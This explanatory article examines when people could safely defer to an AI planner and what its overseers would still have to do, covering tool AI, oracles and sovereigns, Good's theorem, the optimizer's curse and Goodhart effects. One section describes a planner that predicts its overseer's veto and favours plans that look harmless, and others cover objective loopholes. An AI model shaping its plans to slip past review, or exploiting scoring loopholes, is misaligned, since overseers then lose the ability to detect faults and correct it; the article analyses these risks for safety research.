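# Deferring to an AI that computes the best plan: is it safe, and what is left for human overseers?

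## What deferring to a planning optimiser involves

A planning optimiser, or planner, is a system that uses a model of the world to search for the plan that scores highest on some objective. Route finders and chess programs are narrow examples. A far more general planner could draw up a hospital's budget, a country's energy policy or a patient's treatment, and might do so better than any human adviser. To defer to a planner is to act on its judgement instead of one's own, much as a patient takes a surgeon's word that an operation is worth the risk. Writers on AI safety disagree about when people could safely defer to a planner more capable than themselves, and about what work would remain for its overseers, the people or bodies responsible for checking, approving, correcting or stopping it.

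### How the planner chooses

Most of the discussion assumes a planner that follows the standard rule of decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked the rule out in 1944 for gambles with known probabilities, and Leonard Savage extended it in 1954 to probabilities that express someone's own degrees of belief. In symbols, the planner selects

$$a^{*}=\arg\max_{a\in A}\;\sum_{w\in W}P(w)\,U\big(o(a,w)\big)$$

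where

- $A$ is the set of plans under consideration and $a$ is any one of them;
- $W$ is the set of possible worlds, each of them one complete way things might be, including the facts that nobody knows yet;
- $P(w)$ is the probability that the planner gives to world $w$, and all these probabilities add up to 1;
- $o(a,w)$ is the outcome that the planner predicts if someone carries out plan $a$ in world $w$;
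- $U$ is the objective, which economists call a utility function: the rule that turns each outcome into a number.

To apply the rule, the planner multiplies a plan's score in each world by the probability of that world, then adds up the products to get the plan's expected score. It picks the plan with the highest expected score. $P$ and $o$ together make up the planner's world model. $U$ is separate from them, so planners with entirely different aims could use the same world model.

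The scores have no natural unit. Doubling every score, or adding ten to each, does not change which plan is chosen, because only the relative sizes of the gaps between scores matter. The scores are also assigned to states of the world. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* contrasts this with the reinforcement-learning agents of its day, whose only goal was to maximise expected reward and which might therefore hijack the reward signal.

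To illustrate the rule, suppose a town asks a planner how to run its reservoir next year. The planner's model contains three possible worlds: an ordinary year, a dry year, and a year in which the dam has a hidden fault. Plan A is to leave the reservoir low and buy water from a neighbour. Plan B is to fill the reservoir completely. Plan C is to fill it partway. A score of zero means the town ends the year no better or worse off than it is today, and −100 means the dam bursts.

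| Plan | Ordinary year (0.6) | Dry year (0.3) | Faulty dam (0.1) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 80 | 60 | −100 | 56 |
| C | 70 | 40 | 0 | 54 |

Plan B's expected score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × (−100) = 48 + 18 − 10 = 56. So the planner recommends B, which carries a one-in-ten chance that the town loses its dam. The arithmetic is correct. The objective scores the disaster at −100 and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, so it takes only 10 points off the 66 that the other two worlds contribute. A town official who saw only "fill the reservoir, expected score 56" could not tell that one of the three possible outcomes was a catastrophe.

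Winning on average over many years is a weak defence of B here, since a town whose dam has burst does not face the same choice again the next spring. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's argument does not rely on repetition. They proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some $U$. But this guarantees only that a suitable $U$ exists for those preferences, not that the townspeople would endorse the number somebody entered for a burst dam.

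### Karnofsky's "Google Maps AGI"

The best-known sketch of such a planner as software comes from an email exchange about a charity (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute, a small organisation that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He asked Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who thought the institute's work valuable, why a very capable AI should act in the world at all. Their emails returned several times to a comparison with Google Maps. The user enters a destination, sees a route, adds constraints or changes the destination, and then drives the car. Karnofsky wanted an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with human-level competence across all domains, that worked the same way. On 18 May he wrote out the design in a few lines of pseudocode.

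The first line of code builds the objective by calling `construct_utility_function`, which turns the user's request into a scoring rule. Karnofsky described this function as just a human-quality ability to understand what a speaker wants.

The program then loops through every available action (`foreach $action in $all_possible_actions`). Karnofsky assumed that the list of actions was fixed in advance, as was the data, which was more than any person could process.

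Inside the loop, `prediction_function($action,$data)` predicts the action's consequences. Karnofsky thought this was the only component that had to exceed what people and computers could already do, and he pictured it as the human way of drawing predictions from data, running on better hardware. On the simplest reading, it returns one outcome for each action, but the expected-score rule needs an outcome for every world and the probability of that world. In the reservoir case, a program that predicted only the most likely outcome would compare 50, 80 and 70 and choose plan B, leaving the faulty dam out of the calculation.

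The program then scores the predicted outcome and compares that score with the best so far. If the new score is higher, the new action replaces the previous best. When the loop ends, only the highest-scoring action remains.

The program's last line, `report($leading_action)`, opens a display that breaks the action into its parts and shows what the program predicts at different times and under different assumptions. The program then stops, and the person reading the display decides what, if anything, to do next.

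Karnofsky asked Tallinn which of these functions worried him, and Tallinn named the prediction function, mainly because of what somebody could attach to it. A programmer could add a short "main loop" that repeatedly queried the predictor for the best next step and carried out each answer, so that the system acted instead of only advising. Tallinn's example was a program that repeatedly queries the predictor for which packets to send over the internet to minimise the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky conceded that such an extension was probably trivial, though not definitely. He also called the reporting version enormously dangerous, because it would help its user get whatever that user wanted, and he thought it safe only in the hands of well-meaning people willing to let others check them.

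Karnofsky distinguished a "tool" from an "agent" in a 2012 essay, whose core passages appear in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Both calculate which action would maximise some parameter, given the existing data. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent executes the action. Karnofsky argued that programmers can nearly always separate the calculation from what follows it, and that a program instructed to score options and display the result has no reason to trick anybody.

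Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He found four components in the design that he called "magical", by which he meant that nobody had yet said how they work:

- a grasp of the user's objective;
- a world model that yields the consequences of actions;
- a method of search that finds a good plan without trying every plan;
- a function that explains the plan to the user, which he thought far harder to build than Karnofsky's one line suggests.

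The pseudocode loops over all possible actions, which hides the need for a search method. Real planners cannot check every action. As Yudkowsky pointed out, Google Maps does not check every route. A designer would start with a standard technique such as A* search, which uses an estimate of the remaining distance to decide where to look next. If that proved too slow, the designer would turn to a faster variant, which guarantees only that the length of its route is within a known factor of the shortest. His other example was the Rubik's cube. A program can compute exactly what any sequence of turns will do, but computer scientists still took decades to find a method that solves every position in at most twenty moves, and that method did not always find the shortest solution.

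So "the best plan" means the best plan the search found, and the result depends on which plans the search can easily generate as well as on the objective. In the reservoir example, a fourth plan, to inspect the dam before filling it, might score higher than the other three. If the search never generates that plan, the planner will report B, the highest-scoring plan on its list.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

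Karnofsky's tool and agent are two points on a longer scale. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted advanced AI systems by how much they do between one human instruction and the next. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives his definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world to pursue objectives that may be very long-range.

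An oracle asked about the reservoir would print "plan B" and leave the sluices to the town's engineers. A genie told to manage the reservoir for the year would close the sluices itself. A sovereign in charge of the region's water would decide on its own that the reservoir needed attention, and perhaps that the region needed another dam. Somebody has to read an oracle's plan before anything happens, so people can always do an output check, a human review of the recommended plan. A genie allows this check only if its designers add what Bostrom calls a preview, in which the system describes what it will do before doing it. Designers could give a sovereign a preview too, but once it is running, people depend mainly on the override, which is a human stopping, vetoing or changing what the system is doing.

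Bostrom thought the safety ranking of these systems, with oracles as the safest, was less obvious than it looks. An oracle obeys whoever asks the questions, so its safety may depend on one person, which is close to Karnofsky's worry about greedy users. Bostrom also thought the difference between genies and sovereigns was small, and he noted that each kind of system could more or less emulate the others. For example, an oracle differs little from a genie if a clerk asks it every second what to do next and always complies.

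Gwern argues that competition will push systems along the scale anyway. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the overall speed, so a rival who drops the review gains a great deal. Gwern adds that even a pure adviser affects the world. Google Maps only displays routes, but so many drivers follow them that the advice changes the traffic. Karnofsky had partly answered the argument about competition in the 2011 emails, saying that even an unscrupulous owner would rather read the system's answer and act on it than let the system act on its own. That is plausible for someone who wants a single decisive result, such as a weapon design, but Gwern's argument seems stronger for a business that makes thousands of small decisions a day.

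### Deferring on facts, on action and on what is right

People can hand over very different amounts of judgement to the same planner, and the terms of the formula help to tell them apart.

A town that defers on facts adopts the planner's world model. It accepts that the chance of a hidden fault is 0.1 and that, if there is a fault, a full reservoir would burst the dam. It can still use its own scores, redo the sum and reject plan B. Patients do something similar when they accept a doctor's prognosis but decide about treatment themselves.

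Deferring on what to do means acting on the system's recommendation. This also means accepting the facts and the scores, even without having seen them, because the ranking depends on both. Deference is a matter of degree. An official who compares the recommendation with the engineers' opinion and sometimes refuses it is taking advice. If the official approves every recommendation, the AI system in effect decides, an arrangement called a decision handoff.

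Deferring to the planner on what is right means letting it settle $U$. The planner could decide for itself whether the safety of the families who live below the dam should count for more than a year of cheap water, and how much more, and whether people who will live in the valley fifty years from now count as well. It could then optimise for its own answers.

Experience supports some of these kinds of deference better than others. Factual claims build up a track record. If a planner gives a probability of 0.1 to each of a hundred unrelated events, about ten of them should happen. Recommendations leave a thinner record, because the town learns how plan B turned out but not how plan C would have. No later event settles a moral judgement. For example, whether the dam holds or bursts does not show how much the families' safety ought to have counted.

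### The AI agents of late 2026

The planner described so far is an idealisation. Drexler (2019) points out in *Reframing Superintelligence* that the picture of a rational agent directed by a utility function began as an idealised model of human decision makers. The AI agents that companies offered in late 2026 work differently. Each is a neural network that its developer trained on large amounts of text and then on tasks with rewards for success, and it produces words and commands one step at a time. Nobody wrote an objective into it, and it contains no explicit list of scored plans. It may compare alternatives as it goes, but an overseer cannot find $U$ or $P(w)$ by inspecting it. In Bostrom's terms, most of these agents are genies, since they take an instruction, carry it out and wait for the next one.

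Estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete depend heavily on the kind of task. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports a "50% time horizon", which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, in human working time, that an agent should complete half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which draws on METR's data as of 6 October 2026, gives a figure of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (uncertainty range 5 to 61 hours), but only about 70 minutes at 80% reliability. METR regards values above 16 hours as unreliable on that set of tasks, which is mostly software work with automatic scoring. A newer update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's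 Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and the models did much worse on those that call for judgement. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Figures from real work are lower too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of tasks of four to eight hours. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

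## The argument for deferring, and for leaving overseers only the inputs

The argument for deferring is easiest to follow with the idealised planner, whose objective and probabilities are explicit. If a patient can reasonably trust a surgeon's advice, a planner that knew more than any surgeon would seem to deserve at least as much trust.

Bostrom named this idea the principle of epistemic deference in *Superintelligence*. A superintelligence, in his sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain. Its beliefs would more often be true than ours, so people should defer to its opinion. Bostrom offered this as a rule of thumb and hedged it: the superiority is probable, it covers most topics, and people should defer "whenever feasible". The principle is also about beliefs only. Elsewhere in the book Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might not share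 human values at all, so getting from his principle to a planner in charge of a reservoir takes further premises:

1. The planner's objective is the overseer's own, so both give every outcome the same score.
2. The planner has all the overseer's evidence and more, and draws sound conclusions from it.
3. The planner's search finds the plan with the highest expected score on that evidence.
4. The planner therefore expects its plan to do at least as well as any plan the overseer would choose, and an overseer who knows that premises 1 to 3 hold should expect the same.
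5. An override that rests on the overseer's own view of the plan therefore lowers the expected result, or at best leaves it unchanged.
6. So the overseer helps only by checking the inputs: the objective, the world model, the data and the constraints.

A hospital that accepted all six steps would audit the planner's objective and data, then carry out whatever treatment plan the planner produced.

### Why more evidence should mean better plans

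In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a proof of the step from more evidence to better choices. He showed that someone who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Hosiasson had made a similar argument in 1931.

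Suppose an inquiry could return any of several results $e_1, e_2, \dots$, and write $E[U(a)\mid e_k]$ for the expected score of plan $a$ after result $e_k$. Good's theorem is then

$$\max_{a}\sum_k P(e_k)\,E[U(a)\mid e_k]\;\le\;\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_{a}E[U(a)\mid e_k]$$

The left side is the average score if someone picks a single plan now and keeps it whatever the inquiry would find. The right side is the average score if they wait for the result and then pick the best plan for it. The right side cannot be lower, because for each result, the best plan for that result scores at least as high as the plan picked in advance.

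In the reservoir example, plan B had the highest expected score, 56. Suppose an engineer can find out, at no cost, whether the dam has the hidden fault. If it does, the town chooses plan A and scores 50. If it does not, the town chooses B and scores 80 in an ordinary year or 60 in a dry one. The expected score with the inspection is 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 71, which is 15 points higher than without it.

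The town gains only in the case where it changes its plan. If B had been the best plan whatever the inspection found, the inspection would have been worth nothing. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that Good's theorem may be false as general advice. They think the better rule is to make one's act depend on the answer to a question, and that looking first is rational only when it is a way of doing that.

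Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the proof assumes gathering the evidence does not change the situation. His example of breaking this assumption is a comedy scene in which a man who has to keep a match dry lights it to make sure. The proof also assumes that the decision maker is certain of updating correctly on the evidence and then choosing the best act. A compulsive loser would not choose the best act. Schwarz adds in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that a free plot summary makes a reader worse off if they would enjoy a crime novel only without knowing who did it.

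The theorem also assumes definite probabilities. A town might be able to put the chance of a fault only between 2% and 20%. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, show that Good's result does not hold for people with imprecise beliefs of this kind, under the plausible existing theories of how such people should decide.

None of this much weakens the argument for deferring in the ordinary case, in which a planner reads an inspection report that the town has not seen. If the two share an objective and started from the same probabilities, the town should expect 71 if the planner chooses and 56 if the town chooses for itself.

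Under the premises, the official cannot do better by reading the recommendation first and stepping in only when it looks wrong. The recommendation depends only on evidence the planner already has, so an official who has read it still has no evidence that the planner lacks, and no alternative to the recommended plan has a higher expected score. Suppose the official thinks it absurd to leave the reservoir low and replaces A with B whenever the planner recommends A. The planner recommends A only when the dam is faulty, so every such override bursts the dam, and the expected score drops from 71 back to 56.

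### When each party knows something the other does not

In *Adequate oversight*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano treated oversight as a relation between two Bayesians, reasoners who assign a probability to every claim and revise it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives. What oversight can achieve depends on which of them has all the evidence the other has.

Let $E_P$ and $E_O$ stand for expectations on the planner's evidence and on the overseer's, and suppose that the planner picks the plan that it expects the overseer to score highest. If the overseer knows everything the planner knows and more, then

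$$E_P\big[E_O[U(a)]\big]=E_P[U(a)]$$

The law of iterated expectations implies that a planner's best guess at what a better-informed overseer will conclude is the same as its best guess at the truth. A planner that optimizes for that overseer's approval will therefore choose the plan it estimates to be best.

If the planner knows more than the overseer, it can work out the overseer's estimate exactly, and the left-hand side becomes $E_O[U(a)]$. A planner that seeks approval then picks the plan the overseer rates highest. Even if it knew the dam was faulty, it would recommend filling the reservoir, because the official, who has not seen the inspection report, likes that plan best. The report can improve the choice only if the planner shows it to the official or aims at the true score directly. The inputs-only argument assumes a planner that aims at the true score, and concludes that the official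 should defer to it.

In practice, each party usually has information that the other lacks. Plan A depends on buying water from a neighbouring town. Suppose that town's mayor has told the official in private that it will have none to sell. Plan A would then score −20. The planner has the inspection report but gives a refusal only a 10% chance, so it still recommends B if the dam is sound and A if it is faulty. The scores below assume that the neighbour refuses, and 73.3 is B's average over ordinary and dry years.

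| Who chooses | Sound dam (0.9) | Faulty dam (0.1) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone: always B | 73.3 | −100 | 56 |
| Planner alone: B or A | 73.3 | −20 | 64 |
| Official who reads the recommendation: B or C | 73.3 | 0 | 66 |

The official in the last row sees "plan A", infers that the inspection must have found a fault, remembers the mayor's remark, and switches to C. This override helps because the official uses the recommendation as evidence. An official who only saw that A was bad and went back to B would cause the dam to burst. The planner alone still does better than the official alone, although each knows something the other doesn't.

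A defender of the inputs-only argument could reasonably reply that the mayor's remark is data, so the official should enter it and run the planner again. That also gives 66. But the official has heard thousands of remarks this year and cannot enter them all. The official found the missing input by reading the plan, because this remark mattered only once a plan relied on the neighbour's water.

A planner can be more intelligent than its overseer without having thought of everything the overseer has. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a small example in which one party solves a Sudoku and shows only part of the solution. A cleverer party can produce solutions of its own and still be unable to tell whether that part belongs to a complete one, because it has not had the same thoughts as the first party.

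Philosophers debate this issue under the name of preemption, the view that an expert's verdict should replace one's own reasons instead of being weighed with them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the main argument for it, which is based on track records. If a planner answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an official answers 80% correctly, and their errors are independent, they will disagree on 23 questions in a hundred, and the planner will be right on 19 of those. An official who overrules the planner on some of the 23, with no special reason for choosing those ones, will on average get fewer answers right than one who always defers.

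The crux is whether he has a special reason. The 19-to-4 record covers all disagreements together, and the ones in which the official has just heard something relevant from the mayor may go quite differently. Lange rejects preemption for AI systems partly because users tend to assume that a system with a good record has already taken their own reasons into account. He would have people defer by default but withhold or revisit their deference in four situations:

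- the question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable expert, human or artificial, disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

### What the overseer has to believe first

The planner's expectation of doing well is not a reason to defer to it, since a planner with a bad world model expects to do well too. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. There are two possible worlds, and in each a supposed expert gives a probability of 0.8 to the wrong one. A bet pays 1 for naming the actual world and costs 1 for naming the other. The expert expects to gain 0.6 but loses 1 every time. An overseer who guessed at random would expect to break even. A dam model trained on readings from a strain gauge wired backwards might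 behave like this expert.

Dorst and colleagues propose that to defer to an expert is to prefer, for any decision at all, that the expert's probabilities settle it instead of one's own. They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust. In the notation used above, for every quantity $X$ and every threshold $t$,

$$E_O\big[X\,\big|\,E_P[X]\ge t\big]\ge t$$

So if the overseer learns only that the planner's estimate of something is at least $t$, the overseer's own estimate should also be at least $t$. The planner can merit this trust without being certain of its own reliability. For example, the overseer should still trust an uncertain expert that assigns probability 0.9 to the actual world in one case and 0.8 in the other.

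Trusting an expert's factual claims is not enough to justify letting the expert choose. Dorst and colleagues found a case in which the overseer follows the expert's lead on every yes-or-no question, even those of the form "if this, then that?", and still expects to lose by letting the expert choose. A gamble pays 29, −3 or −13, depending on which of three possible worlds is actual. The expert is certain to favour taking it, but the overseer calculates its expected value as −0.26. So a town that has checked a planner's forecasts one at a time has not quite shown that it should let the planner decide.

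All of this assumes that the two parties agree on what counts as a good outcome. If the townspeople would really score a burst dam at −1,000, plan B is worth 66 − 100 = −34 to them, but a planner whose objective scores a burst at −100 will keep recommending plan B. Better evidence does not correct the planner's objective, and it can make the planner more effective at pursuing the wrong one.

The search can also fail. Good's theorem compares choices from the same list of plans, so an official who thinks of a plan the search missed may well do better than the planner. And if a system learned to plan by training, there is no guarantee that its search optimizes the stated objective rather than something that correlated with it during training.

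The inputs-only argument is therefore valid, but it depends on a shared objective, a sound world model and a search that serves the objective. People who worry about powerful planners doubt that these conditions hold. The argument's defenders can accept this and still claim that overseers should spend their time on the objective, the model and the search, and leave the plans alone.

### A terrible plan as evidence of a faulty input

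The best reply is that reading the plan is one way to check the inputs. Someone reviewing an objective with ten thousand entries may well miss the −100 for a burst dam, but a plan with a one-in-ten chance of bursting the dam draws attention to that number.

How much a terrible-looking plan should alarm an overseer depends on how often sound inputs produce one. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some input is faulty. Suppose also that the recommended plan looks terrible to the overseer 90% of the time if an input is faulty, and 20% of the time if all of them are sound. Out of 100 such plans, 10 come from faulty inputs, and 9 of those look terrible. The other 90 come from sound inputs, and 18 of those look terrible too. By Bayes's rule,

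$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{terrible})=\frac{0.9\times 0.1}{0.9\times 0.1+0.2\times 0.9}=\frac{9}{27}=\frac{1}{3}$$

The chance of a fault has more than tripled, though the inputs are still probably sound. A plan that looks fine lowers the chance of a fault from 10% to about 1.4%. An overseer who was certain of the inputs from the start could learn nothing about them from either kind of plan, but it is hard to see how anyone could honestly be that certain.

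These figures are only illustrative, and the 20% matters most. A sound plan can look terrible to someone who lacks the relevant knowledge, as chemotherapy would to someone who had never heard of cancer. If a planner were so far ahead of its overseers that 60% of its sound plans looked terrible to them, rather than 20%, the chance of a fault after a terrible-looking plan would be only one in seven. Strange means to a good end are weak evidence of a fault, because we should expect a better planner to find them. If the planner's own forecast includes an outcome that the overseer finds appalling, that is much stronger evidence that the objective is wrong.

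A one-third chance of a fault does not by itself settle what to do. Suppose the plan will gain 30 points over the town's fallback if the inputs are sound, and a veto, which means using the fallback, scores zero. Suppose a recheck of the inputs costs 2 points, including the delay, finds four out of five real faults, and never raises a false alarm. If the recheck finds a fault, the town uses the fallback; otherwise it carries out the plan. The expected scores then depend on how much the town would lose by carrying out the plan with a faulty input:

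| Loss if an input is faulty | Carry out now | Recheck first | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 | 17.6 | 0 |
| 90 | −10 | 12 | 0 |
| 300 | −80 | −2 | 0 |

If the possible loss is small, the town should go ahead despite its alarm, and if the loss is moderate, it should recheck the plan. If the loss is ten times the gain, a veto is best, because a clean recheck would lower the chance of a fault only to about 9%, which is still too high for a loss that large. If a recheck is impossible, a veto is better than going ahead once the loss is more than twice the gain. Before anyone had seen the plan, a veto would have been better only if the loss was more than nine times the gain.

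A pause is useful mainly because it allows a recheck, but waiting loses points. If waiting meant missing the spring rains and lost 15 points instead of 2, the recheck in the middle row would score −1, and the town would do better with a veto. A veto isn't always safe either, because its score of zero stands for whatever the town does instead. For a bleeding patient, the fallback might be far worse than the plan.

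A good recheck starts from the feature of the plan that caused the alarm. In the original reservoir table, the officials can ask how bad a burst dam would have to be for the recommendation to change. Plan B scores 66 from the two worlds with a sound dam, plus a tenth of the value assigned to a burst dam. Plan C scores 54, so the planner switches to C if that value is below −120. The officials therefore only have to decide whether a burst dam, which the objective currently sets at −100, is worse than −120. They don't need to give it an exact value.

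### When the planner foresees the reaction

So far the planner has chosen plans without regard to how they will look to the overseer. If its world model includes the overseer, it can predict which plans the overseer will veto. A vetoed plan achieves nothing, so a planner that scores plans by their actual results will prefer ones that pass. It needs no special tendency to deceive, because the veto is part of what it predicts each plan would cause. Training a system on human approval could have a similar effect.

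Suppose that, as a result, only 10% of the plans from faulty inputs and 5% of those from sound inputs look terrible. The chance of a fault after a terrible-looking plan is now about 18% instead of 33%. More worryingly, a plan that looks fine used to lower the chance of a fault to 1.4%, and now leaves it at 9.5%, almost where it started. With perfect foresight, no plan would look terrible, and overseers would learn nothing about the inputs from reading the plans. Some sound but alarming plans would also disappear, along with their benefits.

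Good's theorem does not apply to an overseer in this position. Schwarz shows that repairing the proof requires, among other conditions, that the chance of each answer not depend on the decision to look. He describes someone who decides whether to look out of the window and then chooses between a black box and a white box. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she foresaw that the person would look, and $2 in the white box if she did not. A person who thinks the two predictions equally likely expects $1 from taking the white box without looking. If they looked, they would conclude that the predictor had foreseen it and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on the original odds. An overseer's habit of reading plans can likewise change which plans they receive.

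Designers can try to keep the planner from slanting the evidence by leaving the overseer's likely reaction out of its scoring, so that it ranks plans as if they were certain to be carried out. A planner that is unsure of its own objective would also have some reason to let an alarmed overseer intervene, as in the off-switch game, a model of a machine that can let a person turn it off. A cruder measure is to recheck the inputs behind a random sample of plans, including the dull ones, because a planner cannot make a random recheck less likely by making its plan look harmless.

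## Checking the objective

An objective can rank familiar outcomes sensibly and still lead the planner to choose a bad plan. The objective seems like the easiest input to check because it may be a short rule that an official can read and test against familiar outcomes. But the planner uses it to choose among thousands or millions of plans, most of them unlike anything the official had in mind. If the objective mistakenly scores a few of those plans far too high, the planner may well choose one of them, because it selects plans only by their score.

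### Why the winning score is usually too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that someone who ranks options by imperfect estimates and picks the top one should expect disappointment. In its simplest case, quoted on the Effective Altruism Forum page *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and an analyst estimates the value of each with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three is on average 0.85 too high.

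The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, though more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 instead of 0.22. The analyst still picks the best option 73% of the time.

The problem gets worse with more options. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 equally good reservoir plans, and the objective's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 10 points. The largest of 1,000 such errors averages 3.24 standard deviations above zero, so the winner's score is on average about 32 points too high. The town loses nothing by choosing that plan, because the others are equally good.

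Now let the true values vary as well, around an average of zero and also with a standard deviation of 10. The scores then have a standard deviation of about 14.1, and the winner scores about 3.24 × 14.1 ≈ 46. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for what such a winner is really worth. Write $V$ for a plan's true value and $X$ for the error, so that the score is $V+X$. If the two are independent and normal with mean zero, then

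$$E[V\mid V+X=u]=u\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(V)}{\mathrm{Var}(V)+\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

Here the variances are equal, so the winner is worth about 23, half the 46 that the town expected from its score. That is still much better than an average plan, and even a search with a perfect objective would have found one worth only about 32. Under these assumptions, a longer search finds better plans on average, so overrating alone does not make the choice harmful.

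The winning plan's score is misleading when compared with an option from outside the search. If the town knows that its current practice is worth 30, switching to the plan that scores 46 loses about 7 points on average. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which they call "disciplined skepticism", is to use Bayes's rule to pull every estimate towards the average before comparing them, with noisier estimates pulled further. Suppose a familiar plan scores 30 with an error of only 2 points, and a novel plan scores 40 with an error of 10. The adjusted scores are about 29 and 20, so the familiar plan ranks higher.

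The adjustment requires some idea of how large the errors are. For ordinary estimates, analysts can often get this from the data. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions a paper from the year after Smith and Winkler's that also relied on hierarchical Bayesian analysis, a method that uses all the options together to judge how much their true values vary. An objective is harder to correct because its error is the gap between a plan's score and what people would want on reflection. The planner cannot learn the size of that gap from any amount of data about rivers and dams.

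### Rare but very large errors

Normally distributed errors are fairly harmless, because very large ones almost never happen. Suppose instead that ten of the 1,000 plans exploit loopholes in the objective, and that a loophole can add anything from a few hundred to many thousands of points. The planner then picks the plan with the biggest loophole. If the size of a loophole is unrelated to a plan's real merit, the chosen plan is worth zero on average, the same as a plan chosen at random. Searching more plans turns up a bigger loophole but does not raise that average.

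Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general version of this. A distribution has heavy tails if its extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve, as with financial returns. If the error is independent of true value and its tail is sufficiently heavier, then, under some technical conditions,

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}E[V\mid V+X\ge t]=E[V]$$

If the error in the score has a heavy enough tail, someone who demands an ever higher score ends up with plans of only average value, because an enormous score is far more likely to come from an enormous error than from an enormously good plan. If the error's tail is light enough and there is no upper limit to how good a plan can be, the average value of the plans that meet the required score grows without bound as that score rises.

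The title refers to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean only that the whole benefit of optimising disappears.

The independence assumption matters as much as the tails. Kwa and colleagues sketch a case in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero, but only middling options have any error, while excellent options are scored accurately. As the required score rises, the winner still comes from the middling group, because a large error there is easier to find than an option good enough to reach that score without error.

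A spot check can easily miss this sort of problem. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. Each answer's reward is 0.6 times its true acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious feature.

| Answer | How often the system gives it | True acceptability | Spurious feature | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
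| 2 | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

Across the answers the system normally gives, reward and acceptability correlate at about 0.88, which would satisfy most inspectors. But an optimiser picks answer 3, the worst one. An inspector who read 50 answers at random would have a 36% chance of never seeing it.

### When the objective omits something

An objective can also correctly score everything it includes but leave out something people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when this omission must lead to a bad outcome. In the paper's model, the world has $L$ attributes that people value, and more of each is always better. The objective includes only $J$ of them, where $J<L$. Each attribute has a lowest possible level, and resources are limited, so at some point increasing one attribute means reducing another.

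Their first theorem is that if the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its lowest level there. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the optimiser could raise its score by lowering that attribute slightly and spending the freed resources on one in the objective, so the state would not be final.

A minimum might be tolerable, but the second theorem covers the case where it is not. Suppose that any sufficiently extreme change to the world is either impossible or bad for people overall. This holds, for example, when each attribute matters less and less the more of it there is. Then, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, the optimiser will eventually push people's utility below any given level, however low. This is true whichever attributes the designers included and whatever method the optimiser uses.

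Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends content. Its users' total utility is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. With illustrative starting values and a floor of zero for each attribute, the results are as follows:

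| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

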